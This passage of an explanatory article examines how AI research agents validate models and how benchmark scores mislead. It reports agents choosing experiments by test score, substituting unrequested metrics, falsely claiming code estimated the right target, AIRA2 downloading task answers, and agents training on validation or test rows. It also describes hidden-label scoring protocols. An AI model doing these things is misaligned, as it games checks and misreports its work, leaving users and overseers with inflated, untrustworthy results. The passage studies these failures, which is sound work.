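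1. From each of 20 research projects, they took five experiments with a clear order, so that the one with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score, and so on down to the worst.
2. They had the system pick one of the five, ten times per project, for a total of 200 choices.
3. They reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best experiment now had the worst test score, and left everything else alone.
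4. They had the system make another 200 choices.

If the systems had chosen by validation score, step 3 would have made no difference. The table shows how often each system picked each experiment.

| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
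| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst experiment about half the time when that experiment had the best test score, and never otherwise. Test scores had a smaller but still clear effect on Agent Laboratory's choices.

A test score that has guided one of these choices has selection bias, though one could defend some of the choices. An excellent validation score paired with a terrible test score suggests that something has gone wrong, and a careful researcher would investigate before reporting the experiment.

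Luo and colleagues didn't measure how much this inflates the reported scores. If five models each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best model's test score would overestimate its accuracy by about half a percentage point with 10,000 test rows and by nearly five points with 100.

The systems also often failed to report the measures named in their instructions. Luo and colleagues defined two kinds of weighted accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. When the shape measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead, such as its error on the training data. Luo and colleagues found no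 sign that either system was picking the measure with the better score. Still, a manager who asks for AUC should check that the reply reports AUC and not another measure.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can also predict its label well when the label is the wrong thing to predict. Suppose the clinic's staff have been phoning some patients before their appointments for years. Patients with a poor attendance record would miss 60% of their appointments without a call and 20% with one, and staff have phoned before 90% of those appointments. The spreadsheet will show that these patients missed 24% of their appointments (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60%), while other patients, whom staff never phoned, missed 30%.

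A model fitted to this data will rank the patients with a poor record as the safer group. If the manager uses it to decide whom to phone, staff will stop calling the people who benefit most.

Clean splits can't reveal the problem, because the test rows come from the same records. Patients with a poor attendance record missed about 24% of their appointments in the test rows too, so a model that predicts 24% will score well. The manager needs to know that the risk is 60% without a call, but a model that predicted 60% would score worse. More data or nested cross-validation would only make the 24% estimate more precise.

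Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem *decision dependency*, because past decisions affected the recorded outcomes. One remedy is to train only on cases without the intervention. Let X be the features, T whether staff phoned (1 for yes, 0 for no), Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome that would have followed without a call. The remedy relies on this equation:

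E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

E means the average. The left side is what the manager wants to know, the average outcome that patients with features X would have without a call. The right side is the average recorded outcome for patients with features X whom staff didn't call. The two are equal if staff chose whom to call using only the information in X and chance, and if they left some patients with each set of features uncalled.

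Zhang and Coston tested whether language models deal with decision dependency in three settings. In child welfare, hotline staff decide which reports to investigate, and investigated families receive services that make another report less likely. In healthcare, a support programme may lower a patient's later costs, and in employment, a training course may raise a person's later earnings. The model should estimate what would happen without the investigation, programme or course.

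Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models for Python code, using seven versions of the prompt and four datasets (two of them for child welfare). Each request described the data and showed ten rows. They sent each combination of model, prompt and dataset 30 times, which produced 9,240 responses. Claude Opus 4.8 judged, without running the code, whether it would estimate the right quantity. In a check of responses from the newer models, its judgments matched those of one of the researchers on 104 of 105.

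Tests in August 2026 covered GPT-5 nano, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. With no hint in the prompt, none of the 169 usable child welfare responses and none of the 180 healthcare responses targeted the right quantity. In employment, 36 of 180 responses did, and 29 of those came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Five newer models did better in September, but not consistently. The table shows how many of 30 responses had the right target when the prompt contained no hint. The child welfare results here and below are for the simpler of the two datasets.

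| Language model | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 1 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 1 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 26 |

The employment data come from a famous study, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from research about it, even though the two had renamed the columns and altered the values to make the data harder to recognise. The healthcare result looks the worst but may matter the least, because only 0.9% of those patients were in the programme and including them in the training data would change most predictions very little. In the child welfare data, by contrast, staff had investigated about half of the reports.

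Adding a few sentences of context to the prompt nearly eliminated the error in the September models. One version explained in ordinary language that an investigation can lead to services that change the outcome, and that nobody will have made the decision yet when the model is in use. With equivalent wording for each setting, 448 of 450 responses had the right target. With the same prompt, the August models chose the right target only 51% to 57% of the time, and they differed greatly from each other. In child welfare, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each chose it at least 29 times out of 30, while the other three each chose it at most twice. But the prompt nearly states the answer, and a manager who could write it would already have noticed the problem.

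The models often mentioned the problem without fixing it. Given no hint, GPT-6 Astra mentioned it in 28 of its 30 child welfare responses but never wrote code that dealt with it. Together, the five September models mentioned the problem without dealing with it in code in 86 of 150 child welfare responses. Of those 86, 63 included a warning that the model built for the user does not estimate what would happen without an investigation. A user who read the whole reply would have seen this warning, but a non-expert might not have understood it.

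False assurances were less common. When the prompt gave no hint, 5 of 450 responses from the September models claimed to estimate the right quantity when the code did not, or described the code inaccurately. The August models made misleading claims more often when the prompt did provide context, in 131 of 1,619 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, made such claims in 10 of 30 responses to the child welfare prompt with basic context.

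Zhang and Coston tested single replies, not agents that run their code and revise it. Running the code might not help, because a model with the wrong target usually gets a better validation score than one with the right target, so an agent that keeps the highest-scoring script would tend to keep the one with the wrong target.

Even correct code depends on assumptions that the user has to check. When instructed to train only on cases without the intervention, the September models did so in all 450 responses but named an assumption behind the method in only 95. At the clinic, a receptionist may have phoned patients because of something they said at the desk that isn't in the spreadsheet. The patients who got no call would then be more reliable than their records suggest, and a model trained on them would underestimate the risk for everyone else.

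## What happens when an agent searches for hours against a validation score

An agent left running overnight can write and score hundreds of scripts, and it normally hands over the one with the highest validation score. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance is lost by choosing this way. They ran four agents on 22 Kaggle competitions from the easier part of MLE-bench, with 24 hours and one GPU (a processor suited to machine learning) per run. One agent was AIDE, which nearly always revises its best script so far. The other three shared a new set of prompts and differed in how they picked the next script to revise. One took the best, as AIDE does, another used a tree search that sometimes goes back to weaker scripts, and the last used an evolutionary search, which can also combine two scripts.

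AIDE's validation scores kept improving for the whole 24 hours, but its medal rate on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly. To measure how much the agents lost by relying on validation scores, the researchers gave the search the test scores, which a real agent would not have. Using test scores both to guide the search and to pick the final script raised medal rates by between 9.4 points (tree search) and 16.6 points (AIDE). Using them only for the final pick still raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. These are large gains, since the usual medal rates were roughly 40% to 47%, and much of the improvement came from the final pick because the agents had often written a better script than the one they submitted.

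Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting. But choosing by test score would win more medals even without overfitting, because the same test rows are used both to pick the script and to decide the medal. Suppose an agent ends up with ten equally good scripts, each with an even chance of scoring above the medal threshold on the test rows. Choosing without the test scores wins a medal half the time. Choosing by test score wins one if any of the ten scores above the threshold, which happens 99.9% of the time if their results are independent. The 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on what a better final choice could have gained.

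A 90-hour repeat of the experiment, with ten runs per competition, gives better evidence that something goes wrong. The greedy agent with the new prompts reached a medal rate of about 53%, six percentage points above the best 24-hour result, and then declined. The tree search began to decline after about 50 hours. Validation scores kept rising during these declines. Luck with the test rows can't explain this, because the agents were again choosing by validation score. Some later scripts must have had higher validation scores than earlier ones while being worse.

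That could happen even if no script adapted to the validation rows. In these runs, each script calculated its own score, usually by five-fold cross-validation, and another language model, GPT-4o, read the score from the program's output. A later script could rank higher because its split was easier, its scoring code had a bug, or GPT-4o misread a number.

### A fixed split and hidden labels

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested this explanation. Several of them had also worked on the earlier study. AIRA2 is an evolutionary agent that runs on eight GPUs at once, and most of the experiments used the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro. Its scoring protocol works as follows:

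1. Before the search starts, the system divides the labelled rows at random into 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final choice. It keeps this split for every script and every run.
2. The agent gets the training rows with their labels. The labels of the other rows stay hidden.
3. When the agent submits a script, a separate program runs it, scores its predictions on the search rows and returns only the score.
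4. The search uses these scores to decide which scripts to revise or combine.
5. When time runs out, the system submits the script with the best score on the last 10%, which has played no part in the search.

The final model never trains on the hidden 20%. If the clinic first set aside its 2,000 test rows, this protocol would divide the other 8,000 into groups of 6,400, 800 and 800.

The protocol doesn't fix a bad split. A random 10% of the clinic's rows would include patients who also appear in the training rows, and the follow-up column would raise the hidden score as much as a visible one. The protocol also works only if the agent can't find the hidden labels elsewhere. On another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, AIRA2 downloaded the answers to one task.

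Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions, three times each, with and without the protocol. Without it, the agents reported their own scores on data splits they had made themselves, as in the 2025 study. The researchers measured percentile rank, the percentage of other entries that a submission would have beaten.

| Hours of search | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
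|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues give smaller gains, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, and don't explain the discrepancy. It matters little for the conclusion, because even the smaller gains are more than twice their standard error, which is about 5.5 points if the two sets of runs are independent. The protocol also achieved its gains despite withholding a fifth of the labelled data from training.

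A clinic manager reading the agent's report would want to know how far the validation score overstated the model's quality, but percentile rank measures only how good the submitted model was.

### Noise or memorisation

The researchers conclude that the decline in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorising their data. They reason that if the search had been fitting quirks of the search rows, scripts chosen by their search score should have done worse and worse on the test data. But the test performance of scripts chosen this way kept rising for 72 hours, and choosing by the untouched 10% was only marginally better. The submitted script also finished less than four percentile points behind the best one available, a gap that includes the test-set luck described above.

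This is good evidence that three days of searching did not wear out a fixed, hidden set of rows on these competitions. It is weaker evidence about what had gone wrong before, because removing the protocol changes at least four things at once:

- Each script can draw its own split.
- The agent can see the labels of the rows it is scored on.
- The agent writes the scoring code.
- The same score guides the search and makes the final choice.

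The researchers isolated only the last of these, and it had little effect. Any of the other three could be responsible for the difference. If the agents had been training on validation rows whose labels they could see, that would be plain memorisation, and hiding the labels would have fixed it just as well as it fixes noise. Separating the causes would take further runs, for example with a fixed split and external scoring but visible labels.

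If the agents were slowly adapting to the validation rows, the gap should start small and grow, but it was already 16.5 points after three hours. Without the protocol, performance then barely changed between 24 and 72 hours, falling by half a point, which is well within the error. This suggests that the problem with the agents' own scores did most of its harm early. Bugs, incomparable splits and training on validation labels from the start would all have that effect.

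Noise and overfitting are also less distinct than they sound, because picking the highest of many noisy scores produces selection bias. Inconsistent splits make that bias worse. The 200 similar models whose winner scored about 82% instead of 80% were all evaluated on the same 500 validation rows. If every script instead draws its own 500 rows from a much larger pool, the errors in the scores are nearly independent, and the winner scores about 85% however similar the models are.

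Brilliantov and colleagues found a similar gap between the submission an agent chose and the best one it had made, especially when successive attempts shared little information. They suggest that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods among the candidates and not with the number of candidates, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a single long session with one validation method would be safer than many fresh starts that each use their own method.

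### A perfect score for any prediction

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give one example of faulty scoring code in full. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, or whether the person had called it a tie. The competition's measure was *log loss*, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened:

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c yᵢ_c ln(pᵢ_c)

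Here n is the number of rows, and pᵢ_c is the probability the model gives outcome c in row i. The indicator yᵢ_c is 1 if c is the true outcome of that row and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that gives every outcome a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10.

In simplified form, with a correction added, the agent's code did this:

```python
outcomes = ["winner_model_a", "winner_model_b", "winner_tie"]

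# Faulty: idxmax gives column names, but the scorer expects 0, 1 or 2
truth = train[outcomes].idxmax(axis=1).values
log_loss(truth, predicted, labels=[0, 1, 2])   # 0.0 whatever was predicted

# Corrected: argmax gives 0, 1 or 2
truth = train[outcomes].values.argmax(axis=1)
log_loss(truth, predicted, labels=[0, 1, 2])
```

The agent wrote in a code comment that the labels were 0, 1 and 2, but they were words such as "winner_model_b". The scoring function looked for each true label in the list of numbers and found no match, so every y in the formula was 0. The sum was therefore also 0, and the function raised no error. In the researchers' demonstration, three rows with identical predicted probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% got a log loss of 0.0. The correct value is about 1.20, slightly worse than guessing one third for every class.

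No split would have prevented this error, and neither would more data. The faulty script's log loss is zero, the lowest possible, so no later script can beat it. A greedy agent will keep revising that script and eventually submit it, however poor its predictions are. A person would probably be suspicious of a log loss of exactly zero, but a search program that only compares numbers will rank the script first.

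A lucky score can have a milder version of the same effect, because a real improvement then has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible mechanism *lock-in*. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. Their results are consistent with lock-in but do not isolate it from other causes.

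The code that compares the scores can also have bugs. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes one in LLM-AutoSciLab, a system that searches for equations to describe experimental data. Its selector compared some candidates' training scores with other candidates' validation scores. This favoured equations with seven variables, which have enough adjustable numbers to fit ten observations almost exactly. Ranking all the candidates on the same validation data cut the error about ninefold with ten observations but made no difference with other amounts of data. The system's developers had tested it with larger amounts, so their tests did not reveal the bug.

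### One bit of feedback

External scoring fixes the bugs, but the agent still learns something about the hidden rows each time it gets a score. Bertran, Aaron Roth and Wu, in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cut that feedback to the minimum. Their *ladder mechanism*, adapted from a 2015 design by Blum and Hardt for competition leaderboards, works like this:

1. Before the search, fix the maximum number of submissions and the maximum number of improvements. They used 50 and 7.
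2. The agent trains a model on the training rows and submits it.
3. A program outside the agent's control scores the model on hidden validation rows and compares it with the best so far.
4. If the new model is better, it becomes the best so far and the agent receives "improved". Otherwise the agent receives "not improved". It never sees a score.
5. The search stops at either maximum and returns the best model.

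This restores the guarantee that holds for a fixed list of models, which an agent normally loses once it uses scores to decide what to try next. If the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, what the agent does depends only on the sequence of answers it has received. Anyone with enough time could then work out in advance, without looking at the validation rows, which model each possible sequence would lead to. These models form a fixed list, so the union bound applies.

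The list is long but not hopelessly so. The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. With T submissions in all, the other j − 1 improvements can fall in any of the remaining T − 1 places, so the number of possible sequences leading to the j-th improvement is

Nⱼ = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b places out of a. For the seventh improvement in 50 submissions, that is C(49, 6), or about 14 million. The margin of error for the best model after the j-th improvement is

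εⱼ = √( ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ) / 2n )

where n is the number of validation rows and δⱼ is the risk of error allowed for that improvement. An overall risk of 5% shared equally among seven improvements makes δⱼ about 0.7%. With 5,000 rows the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points after the seventh improvement. Fourteen million possible models only double the margin.

The same formula gives these margins for smaller validation sets:

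| Validation rows | After 1st improvement | After 4th | After 7th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 3.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 2,000 | 3.8 points | 6.2 points | 7.4 points |
| 500 | 7.5 points | 12.4 points | 14.9 points |
| 100 | 16.8 points | 27.8 points | 33.2 points |

A version of the bound for accuracy is tighter, by about a fifth when accuracy is near 80% and by about half when it is near 94%. Even so, a clinic with 500 validation rows could not use this method to show that its model beats predicting that everyone will come, unless the model were far better. The formula also assumes that the rows are independent, which the clinic's are not, and the two maximums must be fixed before anyone sees a result.

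Bertran and colleagues tried the ladder on eight tasks, with Claude Opus as the agent, and compared it with ordinary feedback, where the agent sees the full score. They ran each version three times. Two of the tasks used tables, on income and gene activity, and the others involved images or text. On the *holdout* rows, which the agents never saw, the ladder did as well as full scores or slightly better on all eight tasks. The agents apparently needed to know only whether a change had helped. On the five classification tasks, the ladder's final validation and holdout accuracies differed by at most 1.9 points.

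The validation and holdout results also stayed close on all eight tasks with full scores, although some searches ran for several hundred rounds. This agrees with the Kaggle and ImageNet studies, which also had large validation sets. The smallest validation set here had 5,000 rows, and the largest table had 50,000.

### Can a fresh agent repeat the result?

Bertran and colleagues think the agents overfitted so little because good machine learning strategies are short. An expert can describe one in a line, such as a type of model, a few settings and a way to prepare the data. Luck with particular validation rows has no such summary. A fresh agent that gets only the short description should therefore be able to repeat a real improvement but not a lucky one. Their test works as follows:

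1. One agent searches as usual. Each time it sets a new best validation score, the researchers save that version as a *checkpoint*.
2. A second agent reads the log and the code of a checkpoint and writes a description of at most 32 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A third agent gets the description and the training data. It has no access to the validation rows, the original code or the log, and it may not tune any settings.
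4. A separate program scores the third agent's model on the validation rows. The checkpoint passes if its own score is no more than 5% better, in relative terms.

Of 41 checkpoints, 38 passed. Two failures were on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, where the short description had left out details that mattered. Doubling the limit to 64 tokens didn't change the number that passed. The researchers also tried a blank description on six tasks to check that the third agent's results depended on the descriptions. With the blank description, the third agent did about as well as the first agent's opening attempt and never approached the first agent's later results.

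They then tried to make the test fail. They told the searching agents to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs", let them read the validation rows with their labels, and shrank the validation set on five of the eight tasks, to as few as 200 rows. On two tasks they also made 8% to 10% of the labels wrong, which rewards memorising. The agents trained on the validation rows on every task. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

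The reproduction test, now with 128-token descriptions, flagged all 38 and 6 of the other 64. The third agent's score tracked the holdout score and did not keep up when the first agent's validation score rose sharply.

That is an impressive result for detecting such blatant overfitting, but many of the tested models had overfitted. If only 5 of every 100 models had overfitted this badly, a check with the same error rates would flag those 5 and about 9 of the other 95. The thresholds are also too loose to catch the bias that an ordinary search produces. A model with a validation accuracy of 80% passes if the reproduced model reaches about 76%, so an overestimate of one or two points would go unnoticed.

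A pass is evidence but not a guarantee, because there are so many possible 32-token messages that the corresponding bound is very loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation rows, the bound is about 20 points. It also applies to the reproduced model, not the original.

The test would also miss much of what could go wrong at the clinic. If the first agent's model depended on the follow-up column, the third agent would find the same column in the training data and get the same inflated score. Patients who appear in both the training and validation rows would inflate both agents' scores too. Reproduction reveals when a score depends on the particular rows used for validation, and the inflation from these leaks doesn't.

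### Small datasets

An agent working on a clinic's spreadsheet would usually have few rows, full access to them and an ordinary request from the user, and these experiments provide little evidence about that combination. Toledo and colleagues and Hambardzumyan and colleagues report averages over competitions and don't relate the gap to the number of rows. Bertran and colleagues tested large validation sets behind a barrier and, on some tasks, small ones that the agent could read, but in those tasks the agent had been told to win by any means.

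This kind of search is likely to cause more trouble with small tables, because they have fewer validation rows and an agent can try more candidates on them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that on demanding tasks, an agent with a single GPU gets through only about 1 to 20 candidates a day. Fitting a model to 10,000 appointments takes seconds. If each script took two minutes, most of it spent waiting for the language model, the agent would score 720 candidates in a day.

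A few related experiments do use small datasets. In *LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (2026), a language model writes programs that calculate new columns, and the search keeps the program with the best validation score. On small tables, much of the improvement on the validation set did not carry over to the test set. The gap between validation and test improvement was negligible above about 40,000 rows, which is four times as many as the clinic has.

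Hu and Tang's experiments with rewritten instructions used much smaller sets. With 16 questions for selection, the score on those questions at the end of the search was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. These numbers may not transfer to fitting models to a table, which is a different task, but in both cases an agent proposes a change and keeps it if the score rises. Hu and Tang's loops ran for at most 20 rounds.

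*Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on 68 tables with between 100 and 4.9 million rows. A language model wrote 100 candidate pipelines for each table. When that model was GPT-5.4-mini, the chosen pipelines did significantly better than the AutoML tools auto-sklearn and H2O on test rows kept out of the search, and did not differ detectably from AutoGluon. This overall comparison doesn't show how far the validation scores were inflated, and it could hide poor results on the smallest tables, but parts of the design should help. The language model saw only a rough summary of the data, such as the approximate number of rows. A fixed program outside its control split the data, scored each candidate on ten different validation splits, and averaged the scores.

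For a small dataset, cross-validation seems better than scoring on a single 10% of the rows, as AIRA2 does. With 1,000 rows, AIRA2's protocol would leave 100 for the search and 100 for the final choice. The standard error of an accuracy of 80% on 100 rows is four points, so both the search and the final choice would depend largely on luck. Cross-validation would make better use of the rows, and the useful parts of AIRA2's protocol would still apply: someone fixes the folds once, keeps each patient's rows together, and runs the same scoring code on every script. The labels are harder to hide because the agent needs most of them for training in each round, so the scoring program would have to run the agent's scripts itself and pass them only the training folds.

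A fair final score needs rows that the search never used, and a small set of these gives only a rough estimate. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 fresh questions. The improvement they reported was right on average, but individual estimates were off by about six points. If a clinic can set aside only 64 appointments, an error of that size could easily hide whether the agent's model is better than assuming that every patient will come.

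## What benchmark scores show about an agent's validation

Winning medals in most Kaggle competitions doesn't show that an agent is a safe choice for the clinic. MLE-bench, the usual source of such medal rates, grades only the file of predictions that the agent submits. In large competitions, that file has to rank in the top 10% to earn a medal. Chan and colleagues let the agent check that its file has the right format, but they don't ask for or grade its estimate of how accurate the predictions are.

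Suppose an agent writes three scripts with true AUCs of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, and a leak in its validation code raises each validation score by 0.20. The agent sees 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, and submits the script with 0.94, which is in fact the best of the three. MLE-bench gives it full credit. A clinic manager who relied on the agent's figure would expect an AUC of 0.94 and get 0.74.

A validation error lowers an agent's medal count only if it inflates some scripts' scores more than others, leading the agent to submit a worse script. This happened with AIRA2, which ranked much higher with a fixed split and hidden labels than when its agents scored their own work. A high medal rate is therefore some evidence that an agent can tell better scripts from worse ones, but very little evidence that the accuracy it reports is right.

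The competition's organizers also make some of the hardest decisions for the agent. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule. The agent sensibly validated its model by holding out one rule at a time, but the task description had already stated that the test set would contain rules that were not in the training data. The clinic manager, by contrast, may not think to tell the agent that the model is for new patients.

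Some practices that would mislead a clinic can raise an agent's score on MLE-bench, such as the joint preprocessing that Ovcharenko and colleagues found in agents' scripts. Brilliantov and colleagues saw agents arrive at another Kaggle technique, *pseudo-labelling*, in which a model predicts labels for unlabelled rows and then trains on its own predictions. If the unlabelled rows are the test rows, the model adapts to the cases it will be graded on.

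### Current scores

Pro² Agent has the highest medal rate on MLE-bench in a standard 24-hour run, at 70.7%. *ScienceFlow* (2026) lists rates between 50.7% and 65.3% for other recent agents. The table gives more results from 2026, from Hambardzumyan and colleagues, Brilliantov and colleagues, and *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026), which introduces the agent Iris.

| Agent | Competitions | Hours | Medal rate |
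|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 75 | 12 | 64.9% |
| AIBuildAI | 75 | 24 | 63.1% |
| CobraAgent | 30 | 24 | 78.9% |
| AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 | 30 | 24 | 72.2% |
| Single coding session with GLM 5.2 | 30 | 24 | 62.5% |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the agents because the competitions, hardware and language models differ. AIRA2, for example, used eight GPUs. The order also depends on the measure. CobraAgent won more medals than AIRA2, but AIRA2's submissions beat a larger share of the human entries on average (81.5% compared with 72.7%). The software around the language model also affects the results. In *MLExpert* (2026), one small model won medals in 47.0% of 22 easier competitions with the paper's own software and 36.4% with Claude Code. *Praxist* (2026) doesn't compare its results with the public leaderboard, because the entries there come from runs under different conventions.

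### Rebuilt test sets and real leaderboards

Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set, usually from 10% of the original training rows, and compared the agents' scores on it with the human scores on the original test set. They tried to pick competitions where the two test sets would be similar, and checked that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on both. A few of the new test sets are tiny, including one with three images for a competition on kidney images.

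Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025), in *KompeteAI*, checked how well the rebuilt test sets stand in for the real ones. They took competitions from the easier part of MLE-bench that still accept late entries, and submitted agents' predictions to Kaggle itself. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of medals out of 15 competitions:

| Agent and language model | Rebuilt test set | Real Kaggle leaderboard | Both |
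|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3 (20%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| RD-Agent, o1-preview | 4 (27%) | 2 (13%) | 1 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 (13%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| RD-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 (13%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 (27%) | 2 (13%) | 1 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 (20%) | 2 (13%) | 1 |

The agents won a total of 18 medals on the rebuilt test sets and nine on Kaggle. Kulibaba and colleagues conclude that MLE-bench inflates medal rates. All six comparisons support this, but they use the same 15 competitions, and each agent had only one run.

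The last column suggests that chance also played a large part. In six of the nine cases where an agent won a medal on Kaggle, it didn't win one on the rebuilt test set. That should rarely happen if the rebuilt test sets were simply easier. Many of these submissions were probably close to the medal threshold, where a different sample of test rows can change the result.

If MLE-bench's new test set is a random tenth of the old training rows, an agent that validates on random rows is using the same kind of split as the test, so ignoring dates or groups can't lower its score. Chan and colleagues did split some competitions differently, such as a lung disease one by patient and a retail one by holding out the final week. An agent that splits every dataset at random could still do well overall, and would then make the same split on the clinic's data, where the same patient can appear in several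 rows.

### Published solutions

Kaggle winners often publish their solutions, which may be in language models' training data. An agent that reproduces a winning solution needs little validation of its own to earn a medal. Nobody has published a solution for the clinic's spreadsheet, so an agent working on it would have to rely on its own validation.

Chan and colleagues looked for this kind of benchmark contamination in GPT-4o and found no sign that it raised scores:

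- They measured how well the underlying model could predict the text of each competition's page and its five most popular discussion posts, since a model predicts text better if it has seen it before. The agent did no better in the competitions whose text was more familiar.
- They rewrote all 75 task descriptions to hide where they came from. The medal rate was 8.4% with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.
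- They compared the agents' medal-winning code with up to 50 leading public notebooks per competition. No submission reached the 60% similarity that would have prompted a closer look.

A code comparison won't detect an agent that remembers the winning strategy and writes new code for it. Disguising the task description leaves the data files unchanged, so an agent might still recognize the task from them. Chan and colleagues don't claim that their results will hold for later models.

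Results look more worrying when separated by competition date. Ovcharenko and colleagues note that GPT-4o won no medals in the MLE-bench competitions launched after 2022, and link this to its training data ending in late 2023. The dates match only loosely, because competitions launched in early 2023 would normally have finished, with solutions posted, before then. Kulibaba and colleagues tested several agents on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, and none won a medal. Their own agent beat 14% of human entrants in these newer competitions, compared with 47.6% in the older ones.

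Contamination would explain this pattern, but so would stronger human competitors. People who entered a competition in 2025 had almost the same tools as the agents, unlike those who entered in 2015. Kulibaba and colleagues add that recent entrants used outside datasets and synthetic data. Nobody has separated these explanations, and the language models in both comparisons are now old.

There is direct evidence of contamination in newer models on other benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaks 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, with their answers. Neither benchmark is a Kaggle task, but we clearly can't infer what a 2026 model has memorised from the results for GPT-4o.

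An agent can also look up a solution while it works. Jin and colleagues note that some agents search the web or consult a library built from Kaggle material, and their developers often don't report whether they removed the solutions to the test competitions. Excluding a competition by name may not be enough. For example, the second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first contest's winner. Such concerns are one reason the MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions.

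Jin and colleagues built a benchmark that keeps solutions to the target competitions out of the material agents learn from. It has 12 targets and 148 other competitions that agents may learn from, none of which could have drawn on a target. Advice based on those 148 more than doubled an agent's average score on the targets. Knowing how people won similar competitions evidently helps a lot, even without access to the solution. However, the benchmark doesn't control what was in the language model's training data.

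### What reading the code revealed

An agent's code and logs would show whether it validated its model properly or took a shortcut, but the MLE-bench team has declined to release them. Chan and colleagues had a language model check the logs of medal-winning runs for handwritten predictions, calls to another language model for help and attempts to reach unauthorised material. They did not have it check validation. The language model flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions for handwritten predictions, and human reviewers judged all of these flags to be false alarms.

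Hambardzumyan and colleagues published a more thorough audit of their own agent, AIRA2, on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine learning research. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of the 20. They read all the solution code and found no problem in six of the 11. Four of those six tasks involved predicting properties of molecules, one involved forecasting demand for shared rides, and one involved working out what a pronoun refers to.

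The other five had problems of varying severity. In one task, the agent got the test answers from a public source and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published record of 0.78. In another, it trained on public data that included the test examples. In a third, it used a pretrained model that had probably seen the test problems. In the remaining two, it chose models that other people had already trained on nearly the same task.

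Those last two are arguably not errors. Someone who wants a working model would welcome a suitable pretrained one, and using it is unfair only when the result is compared with the work of researchers who started with less. But if test answers or examples reached the model, the score doesn't show how well it will perform on new cases.

The researchers conclude that the clean results came from tasks where the agent had to train a model from scratch, and that every record-beating language or coding task raised a concern. Their own list slightly contradicts this, because it includes the pronoun task among the clean results, and that is a language task for which the agent used a pretrained model. The audit better supports the broader lesson that scores alone don't show whether a result is valid, since the scores gave a count of 11 records and only reading the code reduced it to six.

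### Benchmark datasets that leak

Sometimes the benchmark itself leaks information. Brilliantov and colleagues had to repair the scripts that prepare several MLE-bench competitions, some of which exposed the true answers to the agent.

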